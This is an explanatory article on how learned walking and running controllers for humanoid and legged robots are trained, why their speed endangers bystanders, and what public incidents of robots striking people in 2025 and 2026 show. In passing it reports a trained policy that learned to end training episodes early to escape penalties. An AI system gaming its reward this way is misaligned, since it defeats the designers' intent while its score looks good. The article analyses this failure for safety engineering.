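# Safety testing of learned locomotion policies in shared human environments

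## How learned walking controllers work and why speed matters near people

Legs let a robot climb stairs and cross rough ground, but a two-legged robot also has to keep its balance at every step. Engineers used to achieve this with hand-built models of the body's motion. Many legged robots now use a locomotion policy instead, which is a neural network that turns sensor readings and a command into joint movements many times a second. Engineers set up a simulated robot and a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network until the score is high, so nobody has to write the network's rules by hand.

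This method has made humanoid robots very fast. In August 2026, one ran 400 metres in Beijing in 38.15 seconds, compared with the human world record of 43.03 seconds. However, the score usually measures how well the robot follows a commanded speed, stays upright and spares its motors, and it may include nothing about people. Before a robot shares a pavement or factory aisle with anyone, safety testing tries to establish whether it will change its motion soon enough when a person is in its way.

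### Training in simulation

*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in full how a learned policy controls a humanoid 1.8 metres tall, which ran 100 metres on an athletics track in 14 seconds. The policy receives 63 numbers fifty times a second. Of these, 56 describe the robot's body: the rotation and tilt of the trunk, the angle and speed of each of 17 joints, and the policy's previous output. The other seven specify the commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds and whether the robot should stand, turn in place, walk or run. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simpler controller converts these targets into motor torque.

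The policy starts untrained and improves by reinforcement learning. At each step it chooses an action, the simulator computes how the body moves, and a formula assigns a reward, the score that training maximises. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. The algorithm then makes actions more likely if they did better than predicted and less likely if they did worse. Huang and colleagues repeated this cycle 10,000 times, using eight graphics cards that each simulated 4,096 robots at once, for a total of 32,768. A full run took about 15 hours. Simulated falls do no damage, but real ones can break the robot. In *Exclusive-After outrunning Bolt, China’s robot champion races towards real-world work*, Baptista (2026) quotes Jack Guo, who leads development of the sprinter Tien Kung Ultra at the Beijing developer X-Humanoid, as saying "Legs broke, waists broke" about the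 early trials.

No simulator matches the real machine exactly, and engineers call the resulting difference in the policy's behaviour the sim-to-real gap. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulated physics during training. Huang and colleagues varied friction and motor properties, changed the robot's mass by up to 5 kg either way, moved its centre of mass by up to 5 cm, and delayed its motors by up to 20 milliseconds. They also shoved the simulated robot every five to ten seconds, changing its velocity by up to 1 m/s. A policy that performs well across all these variants does not depend on any single value, so it should also work on the real robot. The team put the policy on the physical robot without further training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPRINT*, did the same with a Unitree G1, a smaller commercial humanoid, and reached a peak of 6 m/s.

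Some of the gap remains. Baptista reports that on the morning of the 100-metre final in Beijing, the Tien Kung team was testing a newly trained running program that had worked repeatedly in trials but did not work on the competition track. Differences between individual robots caused further trouble. A good result from one robot in one place is therefore weak evidence that another robot will perform well elsewhere.

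Contact alone will not necessarily stop a robot trained with simulated shoves. A shove in simulation and a collision with a bystander both reach this kind of policy as a sudden change in tilt and joint readings, and training rewards the policy for absorbing the change and carrying on. *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tien Kung robot that tripped on a rival lying on the track during the 38.15-second run, recovered its posture within seconds and kept running.

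### How the reward decides the gait

The best-known example comes from the same event, the second World Humanoid Robot Games, where Tien Kung Omni, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall and weighing 39 kg, won the 400 metres for small robots in 45.66 seconds. It ran leaning forward with its hands near its face, twisting its hips from side to side. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at X-Humanoid, said in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that the team began with a human-style arm swing, but that repeated training with rewards in simulation led the robot away from it. Raised arms carry less load than fast arm swings, which heat the shoulder joints and use energy, so the robot could not have kept swinging its arms that way for the full distance.

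In *娇羞式”跑姿爆火背后，机器人进化出了最优解*, the Chinese technology column 机器最前线 (2026) describes the scoring rule in its simplest form, with points added for speed and deducted for overheated joints. This account is second-hand but consistent with Han's. Under such a rule, the robot earns nothing for looking like a human runner, and training drops the human arm swing once it lowers the score. Training would also drop any consideration for bystanders that lowered the score.

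Omni's race does not isolate the effect of its reward, and its developers have not published a comparison with another reward. Huang and colleagues ran that comparison for their own robot. They trained two policies with the same network and simulator settings, changing only the term that rewards turning. In simulation, they commanded both policies to run at 6.5 m/s while turning at 0.35 radians per second, which ideally gives a circle with a radius of 18.6 metres. The policy rewarded for its direction of travel ran a circle with a radius of 24.2 metres and leaned more than 13 degrees into the bend, although no term rewarded leaning. The policy rewarded for its momentary rate of rotation stayed nearly upright, and its circle had a radius of 146.7 metres. The trunk swings with every stride in a sprint, so the second reward penalised the normal motion of running.

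The full reward in that work shows what a sprinting policy typically answers to. At each step it is

r = 0.8 (r_task + r_reg) + 0.2 r_style,

where the task part scores speed and direction, the regularising part discourages wasted energy and strained joints, and the style part scores resemblance to recorded human motion. The largest positive weights go to matching the commanded velocity (5.0), moving in the commanded direction (3.0) and a bonus for forward speed (2.0). No term mentions a person. One term does penalise contact by any body part other than the feet, but the training world contains only ground, whether rough, wavy or sloping. The policy can incur that penalty by falling or by touching itself, and never by hitting someone.

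Such a reward gives a robot a strong incentive to hold its commanded speed. If the velocity term has the common form exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the difference between commanded and actual speed, and σ is the paper's 0.5, a robot that slows by 1 m/s without a command to do so earns less than 2 per cent of the term's maximum (exp(−4)). Reward terms also compete with each other. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GaitSpan* that rewards which steady a walking robot may suppress running. A term that slows the robot near people would compete with the speed terms in the same way.

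### Steering and seeing

A locomotion policy carries out a velocity command that something else chooses. Often a navigation layer, which is separate software, chooses the path or velocity, but a person can also do this. *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Unitree steered its winning H1 humanoid by remote control in the 1,500 metres at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025. A running H1 struck a person at the same games. Tien Kung Ultra found its own way along the track with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

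By 2026 more of the teams had given up remote control. According to 机器最前线, the sprinting robots used lidar to locate themselves on a three-dimensional map that engineers had made beforehand, and the operator gave only the command to start. This is real but narrow autonomy. Matching lidar readings to a map lets a robot work out its position, but doesn't by itself alert it to someone who has stepped onto the track since the map was made.

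A locomotion policy may be blind, meaning that it senses only the robot's own body and cannot detect people nearby. The sprinting policy of Huang and colleagues is blind and also receives no measurement of the robot's forward speed. In *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead fed lidar data directly into the network that moves the joints of a Unitree G1, and the robot avoided both fixed and moving obstacles.

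A robot can still stop for a person even if its walking policy is blind, provided the navigation layer above the policy detects the person and lowers the commanded speed early enough, and the policy responds promptly. The navigation layer and the policy therefore need to be tested together. The published tests of a fast policy may not do this. Huang and colleagues measured acceleration, steady tracking error and top sustained speed in response to a sudden 6.5 m/s command, but did not report how far the robot travels after a command to stop.

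### Insensitivity and its causes

Insensitivity is a robot's failure to change its motion enough, or in time, when a person or obstacle is in its way. It has three causes: the robot may not sense the person, it may sense the person but have been trained with a reward that gives them too little weight, or it may act too late. A robot can have all three problems, and fixing one does not fix the others.

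Policies that use vision can also fail to sense obstacles. Wang and colleagues point out that many of them use depth cameras, which have a limited field of view and depend on the lighting. Software then often reduces the camera's picture to a height map, a grid recording how high the ground is at each point around the robot. This map works well for placing feet but leaves out anything that is not at ground level, including people's upper bodies, so the robot can still walk into an outstretched arm.

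When the robot does sense the person, its behaviour depends partly on the weights in the reward used to train it. In the reward of Wang and colleagues, matching the commanded velocity adds up to 2.0 per step, while moving towards the nearest obstacle at 1 m/s subtracts 1.0. If the robot is commanded to walk at 1 m/s straight at someone, these two terms give 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 for walking on and 2.0 × exp(−α) for stopping, where α sets how steeply the velocity reward falls as the robot departs from the command. Walking on therefore scores higher on these terms for any α above about 0.7. Other terms in the reward counteract this, including one that peaks when the robot is 1.2 metres from a person.

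Wang and colleagues also add a safety constraint to training rather than relying on the reward alone. They consider collision penalties brittle and hard to tune, since they can produce a robot that is too timid or one that is still unsafe. The controller Agile But Safe, by contrast, puts a collision penalty in the same reward as speed. Under the constraint, training should find the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost stays at zero, and coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle incurs a cost. This expresses the designers' goal more clearly, but the policy still has to learn to meet it, because the constraint acts during training and does not filter the robot's actions afterwards.

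A policy can fail to learn a goal even when the reward includes it. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, a single network scored the style of all four skills, and under a command to turn on the spot, turning correctly earned only about 0.03 more reward per step than standing still. The policy did not learn to turn. At a commanded rate of 0.6 radians per second, the robot turned at 0.08 and kept both feet on the ground 97 per cent of the time. Scoring each skill separately raised the difference in reward to between 0.10 and 0.12, and the robot turned at 0.59. Although the experiment did not involve people, the same reasoning applies to human safety: a safety term in a reward table is no evidence that the robot will behave accordingly. Penalties can also have unintended effects. The same team had to remove negative values from the style score because the policy learned to avoid them by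 ending its training episodes early.

In the Beijing sprints, robots crossed the finish line of the 100 metres at full speed and ran into a padded wall because they began braking too late. 人民網日本語版's *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026) explains that a human sprinter starts adjusting one or two seconds before the end, whereas these robots received a braking command only once their sensors had detected the line. At top speed, a recognition delay of a few tenths of a second used up most of the space available for stopping. Hard braking would also have made the forward-leaning robots fall on their faces, so the control software prioritised balance over slowing down.

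The rules encouraged the crashes, since the clock stopped at the line, hitting the wall carried no penalty, and the teams wanted speed. The crashes show robots running at full speed with no working plan for what lay ahead, but they do not prove that a sprinting humanoid cannot stop in a longer space. If the robots carried a map of the track, they could also have been commanded to brake earlier. In AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), the sports scientist Parunchaya Jamkrajang said of a running robot deciding not to hit something and slowing down for it, "We haven't seen this yet." That seems fair at sprinting speed, though the G1 of Wang and colleagues had already steered around moving obstacles at lower speeds.

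### Stopping distance and impact energy

How late is too late depends on speed. A robot that moves at speed v covers a distance v·t during the delay t between a person's appearance and the start of braking. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it covers a further v²/(2a). The stopping distance is the sum:

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

The table uses an illustrative delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 4 m/s². The speeds are a slow walk, the H1's average over 1,500 metres in 2025, Tien Kung Ultra's average over 400 metres in 2026, and the top speed Baptista gives for Ultra. The last column is the kinetic energy, ½mv², of a robot with Ultra's mass, 75 kg.

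| Speed | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total | Kinetic energy at 75 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 38 J |
| 3.8 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.8 m | 2.6 m | 540 J |
| 10.5 m/s | 2.1 m | 13.8 m | 16 m | 4,100 J |
| 17 m/s | 3.4 m | 36.1 m | 40 m | 10,800 J |

A walking robot can stop within a pace, but one running at the 2026 racing speed needs the length of a large room or two. In a single year, the winning time for 400 metres fell from 1 minute 28.03 seconds to 38.15 seconds, and 人民網日本語版 reports a fall from 6 minutes 34.40 seconds to 2 minutes 21.64 seconds for the 1,500 metres. Ultra ran the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 m/s from a standing start.

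The assumed delay and braking rate could both be well off. Software in a football-playing robot at the same games took about 0.1 seconds from recognising the goal to deciding on a shot, according to Sun and colleagues. But Ultra stood still for almost a second at the start of its first record run, apparently because it had failed to register the signal. A one-second delay would increase the stopping distance from 16 metres to 24. Braking at 4 m/s² is about 0.4 g, and a biped has to produce that force through its feet without tipping over. Huang and colleagues found hip and knee joints working near 99 per cent of their torque limits at the highest speed they tested on hardware. In simulation, their policy recovered from every test push at 5.5 m/s, but from only 56 per cent of backward pushes at 6.5 m/s. A robot so close to its limits may have little strength left for braking. With the original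 delay but braking at only 2 m/s², the 10.5 m/s runner would need 30 metres to stop.

With these figures, the delay accounts for most of the stopping distance below 1.6 m/s, and braking accounts for most of it above that speed. Faster sensing therefore helps a walking robot much more than a running one. By the same formula, if a person steps out from behind a parked van 2 metres ahead, a robot with the same delay and brakes can stop in time only if it is moving at 3.3 m/s or less. The formula assumes that the person stands still, but someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers 1.6 metres while it stops from 3.8 m/s.

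Swerving can take more room than stopping. Huang and colleagues measured a turning circle with a 24.2-metre radius at 6.5 m/s. On that circle, a robot travels almost 7 metres forward before it has moved 1 metre sideways, and the delay adds 1.3 metres. Stopping from the same speed takes 6.6 metres on the assumptions above. A stronger turning command would tighten the circle, but the robot would have to lean more steeply.

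When the distance is too short for the robot to stop, it can hit a person with up to the kinetic energy in the last column. A 75 kg robot at 1 m/s carries as much energy as it would gain in a fall of 5 cm. At 3.8 m/s the equivalent fall is 74 cm, and at 10.5 m/s it is 5.6 metres. A lighter robot carries proportionally less energy, but energy grows with the square of speed. The 39 kg Omni still carried about 1,500 joules at its average speed of 8.8 m/s over 400 metres. Not all of this energy injures the person. If a robot of mass m hits a free-standing person of mass M and the two move on together, the energy that goes into deforming bodies and machinery is ½·mM/(m + M)·v², which is half the total when the masses are equal. The other half carries both of them forward, usually into a fall. A person with their back to a wall cannot move with the robot, so nearly all the energy goes into deforming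 bodies and machinery.

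## Robots that struck people at public events in 2025 and 2026

On 15 August 2025, at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a Unitree H1 running the 1,500 metres knocked a man down and kept running. Over the next ten months, robots performing in Chinese museums, malls and parks struck several spectators, including at least three children. The evidence is mostly short news items and phone videos, which often conflict.

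### The 1,500 metres in Beijing

Two H1 robots raced for Unitree teams that day, and some reports treated them as one. In *Crowd shocked as robot runner knocks over human at race in China*, from the video agency Newsflare, the robot knocks down an event technician and goes on to win gold in 6 minutes 34.40 seconds. *春晚扭秧歌机器人在机器人运动会上夺得1500米冠军* (2025), from the Chinese outlet 九派新闻, draws on Beijing Daily and Yicai and identifies the winner as a different robot. The robot that hit the man ran for Unitree's own team, in lane one of the first heat, and came third overall. Its operator said it was tens of seconds slower than its best. The winning H1 ran for Unitree's Beijing subsidiary and had no collision. The 九派新闻 account is more credible because it gives the heat and lane and quotes the team's operator.

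The accounts also differ on the man's job at the event. 九派新闻 describes him as another team's operator, while the trade site All About Industries calls him a pacer, a human runner who sets the speed. Newsflare reports that the authorities said he escaped serious injury.

Nobody has reported the speed of the impact. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said the H1s stayed below their limit of 5 m/s. A robot in third place must have averaged less than the winner's 3.8 m/s. Even at 3.8 m/s, a robot needs about 2.6 metres to stop.

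### Whether human error explains the collision

Wang told reporters that the H1 could run without a remote control but that Unitree had used one for speed. Newsflare quotes him as saying "Next time we won't remote control it", and takes this to suggest human error. Other press reports said one operator was handing the remote control to another at the time. Neither Newsflare nor 九派新闻 mentions a handover, so this explanation is not established.

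If the handover did happen, it explains why the robot was heading for the man but not why it did not react to him. A human runner who had drifted off course would normally see someone ahead and brake or swerve, but the H1 ran into him and kept going.

The robot would presumably have missed the man if the operator had steered it steadily. If it had been designed to brake for people, it would have stopped short or hit him more slowly despite the lapse in steering, provided it could see him soon enough. Braking for people is useful in more situations, because it can also help when someone steps into the robot's lane while the operator is looking the other way, and good steering cannot.

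Human error may well have been the immediate cause, but the robot would still have failed a test of whether it responds to a person in its way. If it relied on its operators to see people, and both were busy with the controller, nothing was watching for people. Unitree could fairly reply that a remote-controlled robot depends on its operator to look out, as an older car depends on its driver, and that nobody calls the car defective when the driver looks away. That is a reasonable defence of a racing robot on a closed track.

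The reports do not establish what the H1 could sense during the race. It could run without a remote control, so it presumably had some way to follow a track, but the team may have switched this off, and following a track does not require detecting people. It is therefore unclear whether the robot failed to sense the man or sensed him and carried on. 九派新闻 praises the robot for adjusting quickly and continuing to run. Training with simulated shoves rewards this behaviour, and a test that scored only speed and balance would have counted it as a success.

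### Handovers and lost control signals

Remote control also brought people close to the robots. All About Industries reported that the autonomous runner-up in the 1,500 metres needed no trainer running beside it, while most of the other robots at the games still used remote control. If 九派新闻 is right about the man's job, he was near the track to steer another robot.

A handover is dangerous because the robot keeps moving while nobody is correcting its course. If it points away from its lane by an angle θ, it drifts sideways by

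s = v·t·sin θ

in time t. At 3.8 m/s and 10 degrees off course, the drift is 0.66 metres per second, so the robot crosses a standard athletics lane, 1.22 metres wide, in less than two seconds. An operator can easily take that long to pass over a controller and look up again.

When commands stop arriving, a robot that slows to a standstill by itself is less likely to reach anyone than one that keeps running because its software repeats the last velocity command. The race reports do not describe what the H1 does in this situation. A safer procedure would keep the first operator in control until the second confirms taking over, and would make the robot stop if neither is sending commands. A team could rehearse this procedure with a dummy in the next lane.

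Control can also fail without a handover. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a robot that unexpectedly hugged a student during a dance in Xi'an. The entry attributes the hug to interference from drone signals and records no injury. All About Industries likewise suggests that signals from rival teams made some robots lose their way in Beijing.

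The games have since moved away from remote control. *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025) explains that in the 2025 100 metres the organisers multiplied autonomous robots' times by 0.8, which gave Tien Kung Ultra the gold medal over a faster H1. In 2026 they required all robots to run autonomously, which removes the handover, but the robots still need to detect people. *Unitree's humanoid robot breaks human 1,500-meter world record* (eHangzhou, 2026) reports that in April an H1 covered a winding 1.9-kilometre course on its own in 4 minutes 13 seconds, an average of 7.5 m/s. That is about twice the speed of the 2025 winner, and a robot of the same weight would carry about four times the kinetic energy.

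### The practice crash of August 2026

A few days before the second games, a robot crashed at high speed during practice in Beijing. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) identifies it as an H1 that veered towards the sidelines near the finish, hit equipment and buckled at the waist. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) does not name the model and describes a robot that was still at top speed well past the finish line when it hit a padded wall. It staggered backwards and fell, and sparks flew from its hip. Landymore could not confirm that the video was authentic but thought it probably was, because people had filmed the crash from several angles.

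Landymore also describes a second crash, in which Unitree's new "Superman" robot failed to slow down after a training run and hit an electrical box beside the wall. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) gives that robot's top speed as 12.66 m/s. At that speed, it would need more than 20 metres to stop, assuming a 0.2-second delay and braking of 4 m/s². A robot that cannot brake endangers people beyond the finish, rather than the people beside the track whom a veering robot could hit. Mullick may have combined details of the two crashes, so it is uncertain whether the first robot was an H1 and whether it veered.

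Neither writer mentions an injury. Nobody was in the way, so the crashes provide little evidence of how these robots respond to people. They did reveal the braking problem before the competition, where robots hit the padded wall again. Padding was an acceptable solution on a closed track but isn't available on a pavement.

### Kicks and blows at robot shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, kicked a boy in the stomach. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) lists the robot as probably a Unitree G1, notes the lack of clear barriers and treats the cause as unknown. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) cites a Shanghai Daily report that the boy "was not seriously hurt" and that his mother complained that staff were slow to respond. The parents said that staff had been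 operating the robot, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026).

The claim that engineers considered the robot to be working "as intended" has little support. It appears in the subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), but the article itself doesn't mention it again or name any engineer. The claim could still be true, because robots at such shows perform moves programmed in advance, according to *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026). A robot that repeats a kick accurately will hit anyone standing in the foot's path, even without a malfunction, so checking that it performs the routine correctly would not reveal the danger.

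Wang and colleagues showed that a G1 can avoid moving obstacles with the right software, but there is no evidence in the reports that the Urumqi robot was checking for people before it kicked.

Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object. Lim appears to have confused impact force with weight, because 100 newtons is roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. The peak force of a kick depends on the leg's speed and mass and on what it hits, and could be several times higher, so the figure can't be used to judge whether a kick is safe.

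Lim also mentions an earlier incident in March, when a G1 swung its arm into a child at a festival in Shanxi. The province was almost certainly neighbouring Shaanxi. Asianet Newsable reports a matching event there on 21 March 2026, and OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) also gives Shaanxi, though it places the dance in a shopping mall. Lim's article misreports the Beijing race collision too, dating it to May and calling the man a spectator.

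In Shaanxi, the robot was dancing inside a cordon when its arm hit a boy in the face, and it continued the routine while its handlers tried to restrain it. Asianet Newsable tentatively identifies it as a G1. The OECD entry, also AI-generated, attributes the blow to a malfunction and to the robot's failure to detect the child, but gives no evidence that the robot had a working system for detecting people during the dance. The case shows that a cordon can fail to protect spectators who stand within reach of the robot's arms.

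The most serious injury happened on 12 November 2025 but drew wide attention only the following August. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) reports that a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit to a science museum in Xiangyang. Her mother, who later watched the surveillance footage, said that the robot, under staff control, approached the children, took two steps forward and spun with its leg raised while her daughter stood still. The kick split the girl's lip, and she lost four teeth, two of which fell out during later treatment.

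The museum said that the robot was in rehearsal and that its operator had misjudged the safe distance. The family asked for the operator's training records and the robot's operating logs, but nobody produced them. The company that ran the show confirmed to the magazine 中国新闻周刊 that Unitree had made the robot, but did not specify the model (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026).

The explanation is again human error, this time with no report of a handover. The operator was the only safeguard and had to judge the distance before starting a move that is probably too quick to interrupt. A simple software check could prevent a kick from starting while anyone is within reach. The check would also have to continue during the move, since a child can step forward after the kick begins.

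In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue injuries, according to 中国新闻周刊. There was no physical barrier. Futurism reported that in early 2026 a G1 lost its balance, fell and thrashed its limbs, giving a man a bloody nose. Tests near people should therefore continue after a fall until the robot has stopped moving.

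An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business, and that the remote control is easy to learn. At the manager's park, four trained operators run the shows and staff move the crowd back before any large movement. The industry has no common standard that requires these precautions.

### What a count of accidents can show

In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) sorted 126 events involving people and humanoids into twelve accident modes. The last column of the table shows where incidents at public events might fit. Those incidents do not appear to be in Wen's data, which covers industrial tasks and five robot models, none made by Unitree.

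| Accident mode | Events | Share | Similar public event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall onto a person | 18 | 14.3% | |
| Arm or torso strike | 15 | 11.9% | Shaanxi |
| Motion after a perception error | 13 | 10.3% | |
| Crushing or pinching at a handover of objects | 12 | 9.5% | |
| Dropped object or tool | 11 | 8.7% | |
| Contact with a swinging leg | 10 | 7.9% | Urumqi, Xiangyang |
| Navigation conflict | 9 | 7.1% | Beijing race, Chengdu |
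| Harm from a tool | 9 | 7.1% | |
| Startled person | 8 | 6.3% | |
| Instability while carrying something together | 8 | 6.3% | |
| Control or power fault | 7 | 5.6% | Xi'an |
| Stopping or restarting mishap | 6 | 4.8% | |

The categories mix causes with results, so the Beijing collision could count as a navigation conflict, a control fault or, if the robot's sensors missed the man, a perception error. Wen and a hired annotator labelled the events independently and agreed closely on the warning signs, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The collection of events could still be unrepresentative despite this agreement.

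Wen's events came from 48 research papers, 15 industrial reports and 63 online videos. The study favoured videos from sources such as manufacturers and laboratories, and excluded edited or promotional footage. These criteria make the videos more trustworthy but probably leave out accidents that only bystanders filmed. Manufacturers also have little reason to publish their worst failures.

Even a complete list of accidents would not give the risk, because that requires the amount of time robots spent near people:

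accident rate = number of accidents / hours of exposure.

Wen does not report operating hours, so a factory cannot use the published shares to determine which hazard its workers are more likely to meet. If the 18 falls came from 10,000 hours of work near people and the nine navigation conflicts from 100 hours of walking through shared aisles, conflicts would be 50 times as frequent per hour as falls, even though the table lists half as many.

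The same gap affects Wen's formula for predicting an accident from warning signs such as a slipping foot or a sudden twist of the trunk:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b))),

where m is the number of different signs, q is how often they occur within a short period, and a, b and c are constants. With Wen's constants, P rises from 0.12 after one sign to 0.46 after two and 0.81 after three. These are not measured accident frequencies. To measure them, researchers would also have to count the times when the same signs appeared and nothing happened. If three signs occurred together 1,000 times and an accident followed ten times, the true probability would be 1 per cent. Wen describes the formula as heuristic and its demonstration as a simulation without experimental validation.

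There is no known figure for how many hours robots spent near people at public events, so the injury rate is unknown. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. The Beijing games grew from about 500 robots to more than 2,000, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). With so many more robots in public, reported injuries could rise even if each robot became safer. Many minor injuries and near misses probably never reach the press. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want accident reporting for robots in malls, schools and other public places, but calculating an injury rate would also require operators to record how many hours their robots spend near people.

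## Agile But Safe: a controller rewarded for both speed and avoidance

A simulator can provide the impact speeds and run counts that accident reports lack. *Agile But Safe* (2024) has the clearest published measurement of the trade-off between a legged robot's speed and its collisions, because He, Zhang and colleagues varied the reward for speed and counted the collisions. They built a controller for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. The robot ran at up to 3.1 m/s while steering around obstacles, at a time when most legged robots that avoided obstacles stayed below 1 m/s. Newer systems have since outperformed this controller.

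At 3.1 m/s, a Go1 has about 58 joules of kinetic energy, somewhat more than a 75 kg humanoid at a slow walk. With a 0.2-second delay before braking at 4 m/s², it would need 1.8 metres to stop.

### The fast policy and what it can see

The system consists of four neural networks, all trained in simulation. A fast policy, called the agile policy, controls the robot most of the time. Another network estimates the distances to obstacles from camera images. A value network predicts whether the agile policy is about to fail. When it predicts failure, a recovery policy takes over.

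The fast policy receives a goal up to about 7.5 metres away and has seven to nine seconds to reach it, choosing its own speed and route rather than following a commanded velocity. It also receives the distances to obstacles, the time left and the usual readings from the robot's body, and it outputs target angles for 12 joints. He and colleagues argue that a separate navigation layer has to be conservative because it has no information about how closely the legs will follow its commands. They also trained a velocity-following policy for comparison. In simulation the two reached 4.0 and 4.1 m/s, but on the real robot the goal-seeking policy reached 3.1 m/s and the velocity-following one 2.5 m/s.

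The policy senses its surroundings as 11 distances, each measured along a horizontal ray from the robot's body to the first object in its path. The rays are spread evenly from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right. In simulation, the distances are calculated exactly from geometry. On the real robot, a network predicts them from depth camera images. The team trained this network on about 250,000 labelled images of objects of various shapes, altered to resemble noisy camera images. They chose a network that takes 9 milliseconds per image over a slightly more accurate one that takes 14, because a fast robot needs up-to-date readings.

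The eleven ray values are easy to learn from and easy for a person to check, but they are coarse. Neighbouring rays are 9 degrees apart, so the gap between them is 16 cm at 1 metre and 47 cm at 3 metres. The training obstacles were cylinders 80 cm wide, which cross at least one ray anywhere within 5 metres. A leg 15 cm wide can fall between two rays beyond about 1 metre, a distance the robot covers in a third of a second at full speed.

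### Predicting failure with a reach-avoid value

The value network estimates a reach-avoid value, a number that indicates whether the fast policy will reach its goal without hitting anything first. Its definition uses two scores for each state s of the robot and its surroundings. The goal score l(s) is zero or negative when the robot is within 0.5 metres of the goal. The collision score ζ(s) is positive when the robot is in unwanted contact with something. The value then satisfies

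V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}},

where s′ is the state one step later if the fast policy stays in control. The minimum takes the better of two possibilities, being at the goal now or succeeding later. The maximum lets a collision now override both. V(s) is therefore zero or negative only if the fast policy will succeed from s.

The same value can be written without the recursion, as Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, do:

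V(s) = min over τ of max{l(s_τ), max over κ ≤ τ of ζ(s_κ)}.

Here s_τ is the state τ steps from now. For each possible arrival time τ, the formula takes the goal score at that time or the worst collision score up to then, whichever is higher. It then picks the arrival time with the lowest result.

Agile But Safe defines the goal score as l(s) = tanh(log(d/0.5)), where d is the distance to the goal in metres. This gives 0.98 at 5 metres, 0.6 at 1 metre and −0.6 at 0.25 metres. The collision score is 1 during a collision and −1 otherwise. If a run ends 0.25 metres from the goal with no collision, its last state has the value max{−1, −0.6} = −0.6, and the recursion passes this value back to every earlier state. If the robot instead hits an obstacle 1 metre from the goal, the value is 1 at the collision and about 0.6 in earlier states, which is the lowest goal score before the collision. A run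 that gets stuck 1 metre away without a collision also has a value of 0.6. A positive value therefore predicts either a collision or a failure to reach the goal, and the robot may switch to the recovery policy because it is stuck rather than about to hit something.

Applying the recursion over and over need not settle on a single answer. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version that does:

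V(s) = γ · max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}} + (1 − γ) · max{l(s), ζ(s)}.

The added part scores the present state as if the run ended there. With γ below 1, each update brings any two candidate solutions closer together, so repeated updates converge on a single solution. Agile But Safe sets γ to 0.999999, which keeps the result very close to the original definition. The exact solution errs on the side of caution, because a value of zero or less guarantees that the fast policy will succeed.

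This guarantee does not hold for a network that only approximates the solution. The value network takes 19 numbers as input: the body's velocity and rotation, the goal's position and the 11 ray distances. It learned from 200,000 simulated runs of the fast policy. To allow for the network's errors, the robot switches policies when the network's output reaches −0.05 instead of zero.

Moving this threshold between −0.001 and −0.1 made little difference, with the collision rate staying between 4.3 and 5.8 per cent. The labelling of the training data mattered far more. The theory assumes scores that change smoothly, but the collision score jumps from −1 to 1 on contact, so the team relabelled the last ten steps leading up to each collision with scores rising from −0.8 to 1. The full system collided in 14.7 per cent of runs with the abrupt score and 5.7 per cent with the gradual one.

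### How the recovery policy takes over

When the value reaches −0.05, the software searches for a safer velocity, made up of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. It looks for the one that would bring the robot closest to its goal 0.05 seconds later, among those the value network classes as safe. The search starts from the current velocity and finishes within five rounds of adjustment. The recovery policy then moves the robot at the chosen velocity, and the fast policy resumes once the value falls below −0.05. This method is related to the safety filter, which changes a policy's intended motion when it looks unsafe, but here a different policy takes control of the legs.

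The recovery policy cannot sense obstacles and depends on the search to steer it away from them. In training, it started at forward speeds of up to 5.5 m/s and had to match a new velocity command as fast as possible. Commands went up to 1.5 m/s forwards or backwards and 0.3 m/s sideways. Agile But Safe let the robot drop its knees to the ground to brake harder, which a running humanoid cannot do without falling.

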